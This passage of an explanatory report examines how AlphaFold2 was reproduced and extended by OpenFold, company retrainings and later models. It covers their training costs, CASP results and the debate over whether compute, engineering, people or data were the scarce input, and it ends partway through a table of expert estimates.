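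Ahdritz and colleagues could not tell whether some runs got stuck because of a flaw in AlphaFold2's procedure or an error in their own code. The main OpenFold run came before the fix and was among the runs that improved at the normal rate.

### Most of the accuracy comes early

The group could measure OpenFold's accuracy throughout training, which outsiders could not do with AlphaFold2. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, 3% of the total, and 95% after 2,500. The first 1,500 GPU-hours take less than a day and a half on 44 GPUs, or about eight days in a laboratory with eight A100s.

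The percentages are measured from a score of zero, so 90% corresponds to a score of about 0.82. The last 10% includes much of the fine detail that distinguished AlphaFold2 from its competitors. Still, a run of this length is enough to tell a promising design from a bad one. If DeepMind's earlier designs improved at a similar rate during training, it could have tested ideas with a small fraction of the compute used for the final run.

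The second phase of training raised accuracy very little, from 0.9088 at the end of the first phase to 0.9097 for the best later version, according to OpenFold's notes on the released parameters. The second phase mainly corrects chemically impossible details, such as overlapping atoms.

### Training on far fewer structures

Short runs were so informative that the group could use them to test the effect of training on less data. It drew random samples of between 1,000 and 17,000 chains from the roughly 132,000 in the full PDB training set and trained a new network on each sample for at least 7,000 steps. It left out self-distillation because the predicted structures could have carried information from the full set.

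When trained on 10,000 protein chains, 7.6% of the full set, OpenFold passed 0.81 lDDT-Cα within 7,000 steps. When trained on all the chains, it peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. With 1,000 chains, less than 1% of the set, it reached 0.64. Ahdritz and colleagues compare this with the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 at CASP13 and conclude that AlphaFold2's design needs only a hundredth of the data its predecessor needed.

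The factor of a hundred is too high, or at least poorly supported. The two scores come from different proteins, and the OpenFold networks had newer and larger sequence databases to draw on. The factor is also based on a training set of more than 100,000 chains for the first AlphaFold, but DeepMind's paper reports 29,427 domains. With that figure the ratio is closer to thirty, and even that ratio compares domains with whole chains. Still, it seems right that a better design made up for a very large reduction in the number of structures.

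These runs were also short. They show that 10,000 chains are nearly as good as the full set early in training, but not whether a network trained on so few could ever reach 0.91. Ahdritz and colleagues stress that lDDT-Cα misses some of what a fully trained network learns. After a short run, OpenFold does not recognise the rarer local shapes and is poor at picking the best of several candidate structures for a protein.

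### Withholding whole families of shapes

A random sample of 1,000 chains still contains a wide variety of shapes. To test how well OpenFold predicts unfamiliar shapes, the group used CATH, a database that classifies protein domains at several levels. The broadest level, class, depends on the local shapes in a domain, mainly α-helices, in which the chain winds into a spiral, and β-sheets, in which stretches of the chain lie side by side. Classes are divided into 42 architectures, which describe how these elements are arranged in space, and architectures into 1,385 topologies, which also account for how the chain connects them.

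In one experiment, the group set aside 100 topologies, removed every chain that contained them from the training set, and tested the network on one chain from each. In another, it did the same with five architectures, testing on twenty chains from each. It also reduced the number of topologies or architectures left for training. For the class-level test, it trained one network on mostly helical domains and another on mostly sheet domains, then tested both on domains that combine the two. None of these networks received templates.

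The network trained on 5% of the remaining topologies (about 2,000 chains) and one trained on a single architecture both scored close to 0.6 on topologies absent from their training data. The two networks each trained on one class scored above 0.7 on the mixed domains.

Each experiment had its own test proteins, so the group also ran all the networks on the same CAMEO set, which includes familiar shapes:

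| Training set | Mean lDDT-Cα |
|---|---|
| All remaining topologies | 0.806 |
| 50% of them | 0.786 |
| 10% of them | 0.678 |
| 5% of them | 0.567 |
| All remaining architectures | 0.795 |
| 50% of them | 0.763 |
| 10% of them | 0.627 |
| 5% of them | 0.586 |
| Mostly helical domains | 0.689 |
| Mostly sheet domains | 0.713 |

The variety of the training chains matters more than their number. A network trained on 10% of the topologies, about 6,400 chains, did worse than one trained on 5,000 random chains. Even so, halving the number of topologies lowered the score by only 0.02.

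The tests by class are less strict than they sound, because domains classed as mostly helical contain some sheets and vice versa. The network trained on mostly helical domains still identified 74% of the residues in sheets across the CAMEO proteins. When the group gave it TMED1, a human protein domain made almost entirely of sheets, it failed to form the sheets properly and put a small helix where none belonged. On a rice protein made almost entirely of helices, it traced the few sheet regions along roughly the right path, but their atoms were too far out of place for the regions to count as sheets.

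Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mostly from local patterns, such as how a short stretch of an alignment relates to the shape of that stretch, and much less from the overall shapes of proteins. The course of training supports this, since after 1,000 steps OpenFold's predictions scored above 50 on GDT_TS for ten-residue fragments but below 10 for whole proteins. Local patterns recur in proteins of every shape, so a few thousand structures provide many examples of them.

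The experiments reduced only the number of structures. Every network still received full alignments, drawn from billions of sequences, and alignments contain much structural information, as Marks and colleagues had shown. Ahdritz and colleagues make this point and add that nobody has shown that the design works on problems without a coevolutionary signal. Their results suggest that AlphaFold2 could have worked with a much smaller PDB, but the experiments did not test how it would have done with far fewer sequences.

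### What a retraining can prove

OpenFold shows that AlphaFold2's accuracy did not depend on a trick DeepMind kept secret. A separate team wrote the training code from the published description, rebuilt the data from public databases and reached the same accuracy. However, the team could also consult DeepMind's code and train on predictions made with DeepMind's parameters.

The training took 44 GPUs for less than seven weeks, which is within reach of an academic computing centre or a university laboratory with generous partners. The group still could not justify repeating the main run just to correct mistakes in it.

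None of this shows that another group would have found the design. AlQuraishi's team could compare each part of its program with a finished original. It also knew that the design could score above 0.9, so it had good reason to keep looking for the fault when training runs got stuck. A group testing the same network as an untried idea might have seen it stall at 0.3 for 10,000 steps and reasonably given up.

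## Other open models and what they borrowed from AlphaFold2

OpenFold was trained partly on AlphaFold2's predictions, so it left open whether outsiders could match the system without using its outputs. The best evidence on this is Uni-Fold, a retraining that came close to AlphaFold2's accuracy. DP Technology, a Chinese software company, published it on 8 December 2021, less than five months after DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code. Other companies followed, mostly to speed up training. Later models dropped more of AlphaFold2's design, but some were trained on its predictions.

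### Retrainings by companies

In *Uni-Fold*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe a later version that matched AlphaFold2. They rewrote DeepMind's network code in PyTorch, made a few changes to keep training stable, and trained the network on 128 A100 GPUs for 4.1 days. The test set was 301 proteins from the first half of 2022, all newer than the training data and without a good template. AlphaFold2, OpenFold and Uni-Fold each had an average TM-score of 0.776, and their lDDT-Cα scores were 0.879, 0.874 and 0.880, respectively.

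Uni-Fold's self-distillation set contained about 360,000 proteins, nearly the same number as DeepMind's. An early version of Uni-Fold, not AlphaFold2, predicted the proteins' structures. Unless that early version was trained on AlphaFold2's predictions, Uni-Fold shows that the published method can reach full accuracy without them. Its developers still had DeepMind's code to work from, and they used PDB structures up to January 2022, a cutoff almost four years later than AlphaFold2's.

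The Uni-Fold team also tested OpenFold's mistake of limiting parameter adjustments per batch instead of per protein. Uni-Fold's accuracy rose faster with DeepMind's per-protein limit than with any of three settings of OpenFold's per-batch limit. A team without the AlphaFold2 paper would have had to learn such details by experiment.

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, published its own retraining of AlphaFold2 in July 2022. *HelixFold* (Wang, Fang et al., 2022) reports an average TM-score of 0.889 on 371 CAMEO proteins, compared with 0.886 for AlphaFold2. On 87 CASP14 domains, HelixFold was slightly behind, with an lDDT of 0.793 against 0.802. The group trained HelixFold from scratch, but estimated the 7.5-day training time from the speed of 100 training steps.

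The Singapore-based company HPC-AI Technology worked with the National University of Singapore and others on FastFold, which builds on OpenFold's code. *FastFold* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a training time of 67 hours, again calculated from the speed of single steps. Li and colleagues point out that the group reported only the efficiency of training from scratch, so the results don't show how accurate a model trained this way would be.

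NVIDIA went furthest in speeding up training. *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Nowaczynski and colleagues, 2024) used OpenFold's code and data and completed the first phase of training in under ten hours. It stopped that phase at an lDDT-Cα of 0.9, about where OpenFold's first phase had ended.

| System | Builder | Processors | Training time | Processor-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | DeepMind | 128 TPU v3 cores | 11 days | 34,000 | |
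| FastFold | HPC-AI Technology and universities | 256, then 512 A100s | 67 hours (calculated) | 20,700 | No result |
| HelixFold | Baidu | 128 A100s | 7.5 days (calculated) | 23,200 | About equal to AlphaFold2 |
| HelixFold, faster setup | Baidu | 256, then 512 A100s | 5.3 days (calculated) | 40,100 | Not tested separately |
| Uni-Fold | DP Technology | 128 A100s | 4.1 days | 12,600 | Equal to AlphaFold2 |
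| ScaleFold, first phase only | NVIDIA | Up to 2,080 H100s | Under 10 hours | Under 20,800 | 0.9 lDDT-Cα |

The calculated times are probably too low, because they are based on single steps and leave out crashes, pauses and slow data loading. Using the same kind of calculation, Cheng and colleagues estimated OpenFold's training at about 25,800 GPU-hours and Baidu's group estimated it at 33,300, but the real run took around 50,000. Part of that gap may come from differences in the number of GPUs and the version of the code.

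Companies supplied most of the staff and probably most of the hardware for this work, though universities also took part. Uni-Fold's three lead authors, for example, all also belonged to Peking University. The companies had commercial reasons for doing it, too. Baidu could demonstrate PaddlePaddle, its neural network software, and NVIDIA sells GPUs. A biologist who only wanted predictions could use DeepMind's parameters for free, and Li and colleagues considered retraining almost impossible for smaller research groups.

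### How the training became faster

AlphaFold2 is a small network but takes a long time to train. Baidu's group counted about 215,000 operations in one training step, compared with 3,200 for a language model with fourteen times as many parameters. Many of these operations are so short that the GPU spends much of its time waiting for the next instruction. The group more than doubled the speed of HelixFold's first training phase by merging small operations and small blocks of parameters into larger ones.

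Batch size limits how many GPUs can work on separate proteins. Batches larger than DeepMind's 128 proteins reduce accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues put the upper limit at 256, beyond which training fails. To use more GPUs than that, several have to share a protein. FastFold divides the network's large intermediate tables among them. In HelixFold's faster setup, one GPU can process the alignment while another processes the residue pairs.

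ScaleFold used FastFold's method to assign eight GPUs to each of 256 proteins, and used another 32 GPUs to measure accuracy. A training step was only 2.8 times as fast as with one GPU per protein, because the GPUs had to exchange results constantly and each had too little work to stay busy.

The first phase had taken DeepMind about seven days, so ScaleFold shortened it roughly seventeenfold. ScaleFold still used up to 20,800 processor-hours, compared with DeepMind's 21,500 or so, although an H100 is far faster than a TPU v3 core. NVIDIA saved time mainly by using more and better hardware. Faster training helps a company that wants to test a new design overnight, but a university laboratory with a fixed allowance of GPU time would benefit more from Uni-Fold, which needed about a quarter of OpenFold's GPU-hours.

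### Language models in place of alignments

Two 2022 models, ESMFold from Meta and OmegaFold from the Chinese company HeliXon, predict a protein's structure from a single sequence, without AlphaFold2's search for related ones. They use a protein language model, a network trained to fill in hidden amino acids in a very large number of individual sequences. To do this well, the network has to learn which amino acids tend to occur together, so its parameters store some of the information that an alignment of related sequences shows directly.

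*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports average scores for these models and others on two sets of proteins, 183 from CAMEO in 2022 and 70 from CASP14.

| Model | TM-score, CAMEO | TM-score, CASP14 | GDT_TS, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 0.863 | 0.845 | 78.3 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | 0.864 | 0.802 | 74.0 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 | 62.2 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | 0.837 | 0.720 | 63.9 |
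| OmegaFold | 0.805 | 0.693 | 62.5 |
| RoseTTAFold | 0.780 | 0.654 | 56.2 |

ESMFold is almost as accurate as AlphaFold2 on the CAMEO proteins. It is far less accurate on the harder CASP14 proteins, where even the best of the three systems based on a language model scores 14 GDT_TS points below AlphaFold2. The Apple group attributes AlphaFold2's steadiness to its templates and to its training, which rewards a single best answer. But ESMFold is also trained towards a single answer, so this can't explain the gap between the two, and AlphaFold2's templates and alignments are the more likely reason.

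Language models are also fast, and they can help with proteins that have few or no known relatives. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, a 2024 review, recommends them for very large jobs and for proteins without an alignment. For a single protein, it advises using AlphaFold2 and putting more effort into the alignment. In May 2026, Callaway and Naddaf reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that a successor, ESMFold2, had generated a new open atlas of predicted structures.

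A language model can also reduce the computing needed for training. In *ManyFold*, Villegas-Morcillo, Robinson and colleagues (2022) trained a small predictor of this kind from scratch at the company InstaDeep. They describe its results as "reasonable" and say it needs less computing than AlphaFold, so it demonstrates the approach but does not rival AlphaFold2.

### SimpleFold and the general-purpose transformer

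SimpleFold removes much more of AlphaFold2, including the alignment, the table of residue pairs and the triangle updates. Apple's researchers built it from standard transformer blocks, general-purpose components that image generators also use, and treated the protein's sequence the way those generators treat a text prompt.

The training method is called flow matching. The program takes the true coordinates x of a protein's atoms and a set of random coordinates ε, and mixes them:

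x_t = t · x + (1 − t) · ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real structure. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and features of the sequence from Meta's language model ESM2. It learns to predict x − ε, the direction the atoms have to move. Training also penalises errors in the distances between nearby atoms. To predict a new structure, the program starts from random positions and follows the network's directions in small steps until t reaches 1.

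Unlike AlphaFold2's structure module, SimpleFold has no built-in treatment of rotations. It has to learn from randomly rotated training examples that orientation doesn't matter.

Apple trained six versions of SimpleFold, from 100 million parameters, about the size of AlphaFold2, to 3 billion. From the smallest version to the largest, the TM score rises from 0.611 to 0.720 on the CASP14 proteins, but only from 0.803 to 0.837 on CAMEO. Size therefore helps most on the harder CASP14 proteins, but even the largest version, thirty times the size of AlphaFold2, does not match AlphaFold2's accuracy. The smallest version is more interesting for a laboratory with little money, since it runs on a laptop and keeps most of the accuracy on easier proteins.

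Wang and colleagues at Apple present SimpleFold as a challenge to the belief that good predictions need components designed specially for proteins. Their results support the view that the network a user runs can do without them. The results are weaker evidence about how anyone could first have reached such accuracy, because the largest version was trained mostly on earlier models' predictions. Apple used about 160,000 experimental structures from the PDB, which made up fewer than 2% of the total, along with 270,000 predictions from DeepMind's public database and 8.6 million more from a collection that combines AlphaFold2's predictions with ESMFold's.

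### What each model took

The models differ in what they took from AlphaFold2: its architecture, its code, its loss function, or its predicted structures. D-I-TASSER, the last in the table, is an academic system from Yang Zhang's group.

| Model | Taken from AlphaFold2 | New or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Uni-Fold | Architecture, error measures and code, which the company rewrote | Small changes to the network; distilled structures from an early Uni-Fold |
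| HelixFold | Architecture, training settings and code, which Baidu rewrote | Faster operations; division of work between GPUs |
| FastFold | Architecture, through OpenFold's code | Division of the intermediate tables among GPUs |
| ScaleFold | Architecture, through OpenFold's code and data | Faster operations and data loading |
| OmegaFold | Error measured relative to each residue's position and orientation | Language model in place of the alignment |
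| ESMFold | The same kind of error measure; table of residue pairs with triangle updates; predicted structures | Language model in place of the alignment |
| SimpleFold | Predicted structures | General-purpose network; flow matching |
| D-I-TASSER | Predicted geometry of each protein | Combination with other predictions in a folding simulation |

A model can borrow AlphaFold2's architecture or its predicted structures without needing both. Uni-Fold copied the architecture and generated its own predicted structures. SimpleFold has a very different architecture but learned mostly from the predictions of AlphaFold2 and of ESMFold, which itself borrowed from AlphaFold2. None of these models shows that a group would have succeeded without borrowing either the architecture or the predictions.

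As with RoseTTAFold2, training on AlphaFold2's predictions weakens a model's value as independent evidence, because the network can learn AlphaFold2's answers. If DeepMind had never worked on proteins, an academic group in 2021 would have had the 160,000 experimental structures but not the millions of predicted ones.

Apple's researchers also borrowed AlphaFold2's confidence estimates, which they used to filter their training data. They kept only high-confidence predictions, for example those with an average estimated lDDT above 85 out of 100 in one part of the data. Without reliable estimates, many wrong structures would have ended up in the training set.

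This objection does not apply to the language models, which learn from sequences alone, so ESM2 would have been possible without AlphaFold2. It remains uncertain how accurate a predictor built on ESM2 would be if it had trained only on experimental structures and its own predictions. Training SimpleFold this way would show how much of its accuracy comes from its general-purpose design.

### The leading entries at CASP15, CASP16 and CASP17

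At CASP15 in 2022, the largest gains were in predicting complexes of several proteins, which the first AlphaFold2 had not been designed to do. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), the organisers' page for the latest round, attributes the progress in 2020 and 2022 mainly to deep learning, "particularly AlphaFold2 and other methods built around it". Academic groups had thus made real advances, but largely by improving AlphaFold2's inputs or how they used its outputs.

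One way to do this is to run AlphaFold2 many times with varied settings and choose among the results. According to the 2024 review, AFSample, a program that does this, is the most promising option for proteins on which other approaches fail, though it needs much more computing. Unlike DeepMind's repeated runs at CASP14, AFSample is meant to produce a wide range of structures, one of which may be right when the usual prediction is wrong.

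D-I-TASSER is the clearest example of an academic system that did better than AlphaFold2 on part of the problem. It keeps the folding simulation of Zhang's older I-TASSER program but guides it with distances and other geometry predicted by neural networks. According to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, another 2024 review, AlphaFold2 supplies some of that geometry, and D-I-TASSER ranked first in CASP15's assessment of how well entrants placed a protein's domains relative to one another.

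That result makes sense given AlphaFold2's weaknesses. Mo, Jia and Zhang (2026) explain in *Beyond structure prediction* that a model can have every domain right and still be wrong overall if the domains are at the wrong angle to each other. A simulation can use evidence from several sources to correct the arrangement. D-I-TASSER is therefore good evidence that academic methods still had something to add after 2021, but it can't show that academics would have overtaken AlphaFold2 by themselves, because it starts from AlphaFold2's predictions.

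Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, judge that predicting the structure of single proteins was largely solved by CASP16 in 2024, with "barely any space" for improvement in the backbone. DeepMind released AlphaFold3 during the round, and many groups integrated it effectively, according to the abstract of the *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. The leading academic entries had moved from AlphaFold2 to AlphaFold3 within a single prediction season. CASP's organisers nevertheless see signs of a plateau in the overall results.

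For CASP17 in 2026, the organisers chose targets on which deep learning still does badly, including antibodies bound to their antigens, membrane proteins, very large complexes and proteins with few known relatives. For complexes, they also arranged a second stage in which another team gives entrants large sets of models made with AlphaFold.

The joint team from Nankai University and Tianjin's supercomputing centre, which came first for single proteins, also took several first places for complexes, including those involving antibodies and other immune molecules. 毛 and 杨, drawing on the Tianjin centre's account, report that the team's system, EnsembleFold, widens the search for related sequences, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best of their structures. They do not name the engines, so it is unclear how much of the system comes from AlphaFold. In any case, coming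 first by selecting well among several predictors is a different achievement from building one.

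## Whether compute, engineering, people or data was the scarce input

DeepMind and the academic groups trained on the same public archive of protein structures. The archive was by far the most expensive input, but access to it can't explain why DeepMind came first. The other possible explanations are computing power, engineering and people, and AlphaFold2 specialists disagree about how much each mattered.

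### What every group had for free

John Jumper led the AlphaFold2 team and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and David Baker. Jumper, in *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a talk to start-up founders, says that measuring one structure costs on the order of $100,000. Hassabis (2024), in the slides for his Nobel lecture, gives about 170,000 structures as the starting point for training AlphaFold. Together, the two figures give a rough replacement cost for the PDB at that time:

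170,000 × $100,000 = $17 billion

At the same price, the 251,806 entries that existed in April 2026 would cost about $25 billion. These sums are probably too high, because laboratories often measure the same protein several times, and repeat measurements should cost less. Counting each of the roughly 100,000 distinct proteins only once gives about $10 billion.

AlphaFold2 might have worked with less data. In short training runs, OpenFold did nearly as well with 10,000 protein chains as with the full set. But measuring even 10,000 structures would cost about $1 billion, and DeepMind would have been unlikely to spend that before it knew whether its method worked. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi partly credits the Structural Genomics Initiative, a large funded effort to measure structures, with creating the conditions for DeepMind's work.

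Protein sequences are much cheaper to obtain than structures, and according to Jumper, scientists are learning them about 3,000 times as fast. The sequence databases were public too, including the one made specially for DeepMind. But turning sequences into alignments took OpenFold more than four million processor-hours. At an assumed 3 to 5 cents per hour, that would cost $120,000 to $200,000, probably more than the training run itself.

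CASP was also free to enter. Jumper argues that developers always end up fitting their ideas to the tests they already know, so they can learn what works only from an outside test on unseen problems. Outeiral writes in *AlphaFold 2 is here* that protein scientists took many years to define the prediction problem and find a good way to score it. DeepMind could start with a clear goal and a trusted way to measure progress.

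### What the final training runs cost

The final training runs were cheap by comparison. An upper limit on the number of arithmetic operations in a run is

operations ≤ processor-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second

For AlphaFold2, this gives 33,800 × 3,600 × 61.5 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²¹. The table uses the manufacturers' peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic. The rental costs assume $1 to $3 per processor-hour, roughly what cloud providers charge for data-centre processors of these generations. RoseTTAFold's training time comes from *LightRoseTTA*, a paper about a smaller successor.

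| System | Processors and time | Processor-hours | Peak speed per processor (trillion operations per second) | Operations, at most | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trRosetta (five networks) | 1 Titan RTX, 9 days per network | 1,080 | 130 | 5 × 10²⁰ | $1,100–3,200 |
| RoseTTAFold | 8 V100s, 30 days | 5,760 | 125 | 2.6 × 10²¹ | $5,800–17,000 |
| AlphaFold2 | 128 TPU v3 cores, 11 days | 33,800 | 61.5 | 7.5 × 10²¹ | $34,000–101,000 |
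| OpenFold | 44 A100s, 47 days | 50,000 | 312 | 5.6 × 10²² | $50,000–150,000 |

The limits on operations are loose. If trRosetta and RoseTTAFold used 32-bit arithmetic, their true limits are about an eighth of those shown. Training OpenFold and AlphaFold2 must have taken similar numbers of operations, because the networks are nearly the same and were trained on about the same number of examples. But OpenFold's limit is more than seven times AlphaFold2's, so its GPUs can't have run at much more than an eighth of their peak speed.

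Even at the highest price in the table, AlphaFold2's final run would have cost about as much as measuring a single protein structure. Jumper describes the run as within the scope of academic resources.

Training AlphaFold2 also took far less compute than training a current general-purpose model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the article, quotes it as saying that in many cases they used "considerably less". A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have used at least 13,000 times as many as AlphaFold2, and a model trained with a tenth of that would still have used more than a thousand times as many.

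The difference in budgets is larger still. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $4.5 million an hour, enough to pay for AlphaFold2's final run in under a minute and a half.

General-purpose models, like AlphaFold2, have benefited from better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of these models' recent improvement to better algorithms, though he still considers computing power an important foundation.

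### The cost of failed experiments

Jumper warns against focusing on the computing used for the final model, because most computing goes into ideas that don't work. DeepMind has never published how much it used on those ideas, but two scenarios suggest the possible range.

In the first case, the team used little compute per experiment. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 3% of its training, so a run of that length is enough to test many ideas. A thousand such tests of AlphaFold2 would have taken about a million core-hours and cost $1 million to $3 million. A university group could raise that from a large grant or a generous sponsor.

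In the second, computing was practically unlimited. Outeiral's friends at Google told him that individual employees there often had access to resources similar to AlphaFold2's 128 cores. If each of the team's nineteen equal contributors had kept that many cores busy for two years, they would have used

19 × 128 × 17,520 hours ≈ 43 million core-hours

and the bill would have been $43 million to $128 million. No academic group in the field could have paid that.

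The true figure could be anywhere between these figures, and how much computing power mattered depends largely on where it falls. At the low end, staff would have cost more than computing. A rough estimate is that AlphaFold2 took 38 person-years, which would have cost about $11 million at an assumed $300,000 per person-year for salary and overheads.

### Two readings of the AlphaFold2 paper

Outeiral and AlQuraishi published their conclusions in July 2021, soon after DeepMind's paper came out. Outeiral was finishing a doctorate in the field, and AlQuraishi ran a laboratory that worked on the same problem.

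Outeiral had hoped that DeepMind had discovered some powerful principle of protein folding, but he found none. He thought that "superb deep learning engineering" and computing power had made clever but familiar ideas work. His main evidence was the supplement, which is full of small design choices with no obvious reason. For instance, one kind of attention has an extra step that controls how much information passes through, while another does not. He argued that nobody could work out such details in advance, so the team must have tried and discarded many versions. He concluded that an academic group with similar ideas would have lacked both the resources and the engineering skill to make them work.

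AlQuraishi expected to find that DeepMind had used its hardware to brute-force problems that other groups would have to solve with ingenuity. He writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that the truth was almost the opposite. His examples of how DeepMind saved compute include the short training stretches and a form of recycling that needs little computation.

AlQuraishi also saw more originality in the ideas than Outeiral did. His favourite example is how AlphaFold2 divides its work between a table of residue pairs and a simple list with one entry per residue. The table acts as a kind of memory that helps the network relate distant parts of the chain, but the network builds the final structure mainly from the list. Earlier methods had to turn a two-dimensional table of distances into a three-dimensional chain, which he had always found awkward.

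Outeiral and AlQuraishi both thought highly of the engineering, but Outeiral meant the long trial and error that large resources made possible, while AlQuraishi meant careful software that reduced the need for them. He thought universities would find this the hardest part to copy. Governments can buy more computers for researchers, but building a permanent staff of professional software engineers is "a much taller order".

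Jumper's account is closer to AlQuraishi's. He names data, computing power and research as the three ingredients of any machine learning project and thinks people talk too much about the first two. In his view, research made the difference because everyone had the same data and the final run was affordable. He cites OpenFold's experiments with small training sets as evidence that research was worth a hundredfold increase in data. The experiments support his broader point, though that factor is probably too high.

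Jumper has an obvious interest in stressing his team's research, but his account of it allows for much of the trial and error that Outeiral describes. He says the system improved about one per cent at a time, through many "midscale ideas" and much experimentation.

### Were the ideas already known?

Many parts of AlphaFold2 had precedents outside DeepMind. AlQuraishi's RGN and another academic system, NEMO, had already been trained end to end, from sequence to coordinates. AlQuraishi believes that a published network by John Ingraham and colleagues inspired invariant point attention. In February 2021, Facebook's AI researchers published a network that works on the raw alignment, and he thinks they developed it at about the same time as DeepMind developed its own. *CopulaNet* (Ju, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), published two months before DeepMind's paper, also learns coevolution directly from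 the alignment, but it folds the protein in much the same way as trRosetta.

None of these systems came close to AlphaFold2. RGN and NEMO used little or no information from related sequences, which AlQuraishi later called a possible strategic mistake. Adopting the fashionable transformer was not enough either. Jumper says that replacing the older image-style network with a standard transformer left the accuracy "about the same", and that the gains came only with many further ideas.

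Outeiral's claim that DeepMind had already disclosed its ideas in the talk is also too strong, because Baker's group did not learn several of them from it. One was the use of triangles, which Outeiral himself calls clever and credits with solving a classical problem.

DeepMind's ablations fit the view that many ideas contributed and none was decisive. Jumper gives the example of equivariance, the built-in treatment of rotations, which many researchers thought was the key to AlphaFold2's success. He estimates that AlphaFold2 scored about 30 GDT_TS points higher than the first AlphaFold, and that equivariance accounts for two or three of those points.

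When AlQuraishi learned at CASP14 that AlphaFold2 refined its structures with an equivariant network, his group had been working on a similar approach for two years. He wrote that heavy computing requirements had slowed the work. Ablations later suggested that the equivariant network added little. A group that can test ten ideas at once loses much less when one of them turns out to be unimportant. His experience therefore supports Outeiral's view that computing power mattered, though for finding the design rather than for training the final network.

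### Was computing power decisive?

RoseTTAFold offers the best test of whether compute was the scarce input, because Baek and colleagues named limited hardware as a possible reason for its lower accuracy. Memory limits meant they could train only on short stretches of protein sequence, but AlphaFold2 used stretches no longer than theirs for most of its training, so this can't explain much of the gap. RoseTTAFold was also the larger network by parameter count, with 130 million according to *LightRoseTTA*, compared with about 93 million for AlphaFold2.

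The length of the final run doesn't explain the gap well either. RoseTTAFold's 5,760 GPU-hours on V100s correspond to roughly 2,300 hours on A100s, because a V100 has about 40% of an A100's peak speed. OpenFold had reached 95% of its final accuracy after 2,500 A100-hours. Part of OpenFold's training data came from AlphaFold2's predictions, which may have helped, and peak speeds allow only a rough comparison. Even so, if Baker's group had known AlphaFold2's design, it could probably have achieved most of AlphaFold2's accuracy with the computing time it had.

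GPU memory still limited which designs academics could try. One alignment in CopulaNet's training set had 64,780 sequences, but its developers could use at most 1,000 at a time because more would not fit on their GPU. RoseTTAFold had the same limit. AlphaFold2 avoided the problem by doing less computation on most of its sequences, so better hardware was not the only solution.

The cost of training OpenFold, however, suggests that compute was scarce. A well-connected laboratory can afford a run priced at $50,000 to $150,000, but AlQuraishi's group could not justify a second one just to correct its known mistakes. An academic group that had to find the design itself would have needed many runs, if only short ones, and would have had to ration them.

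On this evidence, AlQuraishi was right that the ideas were substantial and that DeepMind used its hardware economically in the final system. Outeiral was probably right that DeepMind had the resources for far more failed experiments than its competitors, though nobody outside the company knows how many it ran.

AlQuraishi's prediction about software engineering held up in his own project. OpenFold ran faster than DeepMind's program, but his laboratory built it with help from engineers at NVIDIA and other partners. A university can therefore borrow professional engineers when it has a clear specification and the partners want the result. It would be harder to borrow them for two years of open-ended research that might come to nothing.

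### The people and how they worked

In December 2020, AlQuraishi considered why DeepMind had succeeded rather than an academic group. He put the particular people on the team first among the reasons. He had repeatedly heard others talk about the team as an "amorphous blob", as if anyone could have replaced its members. He thought a different set of people would probably have got a different result, even within DeepMind.

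Jumper's career suggests why such people were hard to find. He trained as a physicist, left a doctoral programme and joined a company that simulated protein movements on custom-built chips. When he returned to university for a doctorate in biophysics, he no longer had that hardware. He didn't want to do the same work with less computing power, so he turned to statistics and machine learning. By the time he joined DeepMind, he knew both proteins and machine learning, and had practice replacing computing power with better methods.

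AlQuraishi ranked organisation second in importance, behind the people themselves and ahead of resources. DeepMind's researchers were professionals who had each mastered at least one discipline, stayed in the same job for years and had few administrative duties. In a university laboratory, students and postdoctoral researchers leave just as they become experienced. This turnover makes long technical projects harder, though AlQuraishi doesn't see it as a fault, because training people is a university's main purpose.

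AlQuraishi also pointed to the way academics get credit. DeepMind's CASP14 abstract listed eighteen people as joint first authors. Academics need papers on which their own name comes first, so a young researcher who spends two years improving one component of a shared system takes a career risk. He concluded that universities could never coordinate people the way DeepMind did.

Secrecy kept Xu's and Zhang's groups from combining their methods before CASP13, which supports him on this point. At a single company, the two groups would probably have been on the same team.

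The later academic projects show that "never" is too strong. OpenFold brought together a team from universities and companies, and Baker's laboratory kept some of its experienced people from trRosetta to RoseTTAFold. But both projects began after DeepMind had shown that the goal was achievable, and it is easier to persuade people to share credit for a project that is likely to succeed.

Company organisation was not enough either. Tencent also entered CASP14, presumably with professional staff and plenty of hardware, and finished far behind AlphaFold2, as every other entrant did. The comparison is weak because Tencent may have assigned only a few people to the problem, but it gives some support to AlQuraishi's view that the particular team mattered more than the kind of institution.

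## How long academic groups would have needed without DeepMind

Estimates of how long academics would have needed to match AlphaFold2 range from two to ten years. Both figures come from a conversation between AlQuraishi and a friend soon after CASP14. The trend in CASP scores and the history of the ideas behind AlphaFold2 suggest a figure in between.

### Expert estimates

AlQuraishi's own view changed several times:

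| Date | Source | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AlQuraishi | Most targets above 90 GDT_TS only in the late 2020s | The first AlphaFold's results |
| Soon after CASP14 | AlQuraishi | Ten years | AlphaFold2's results and DeepMind's talk |
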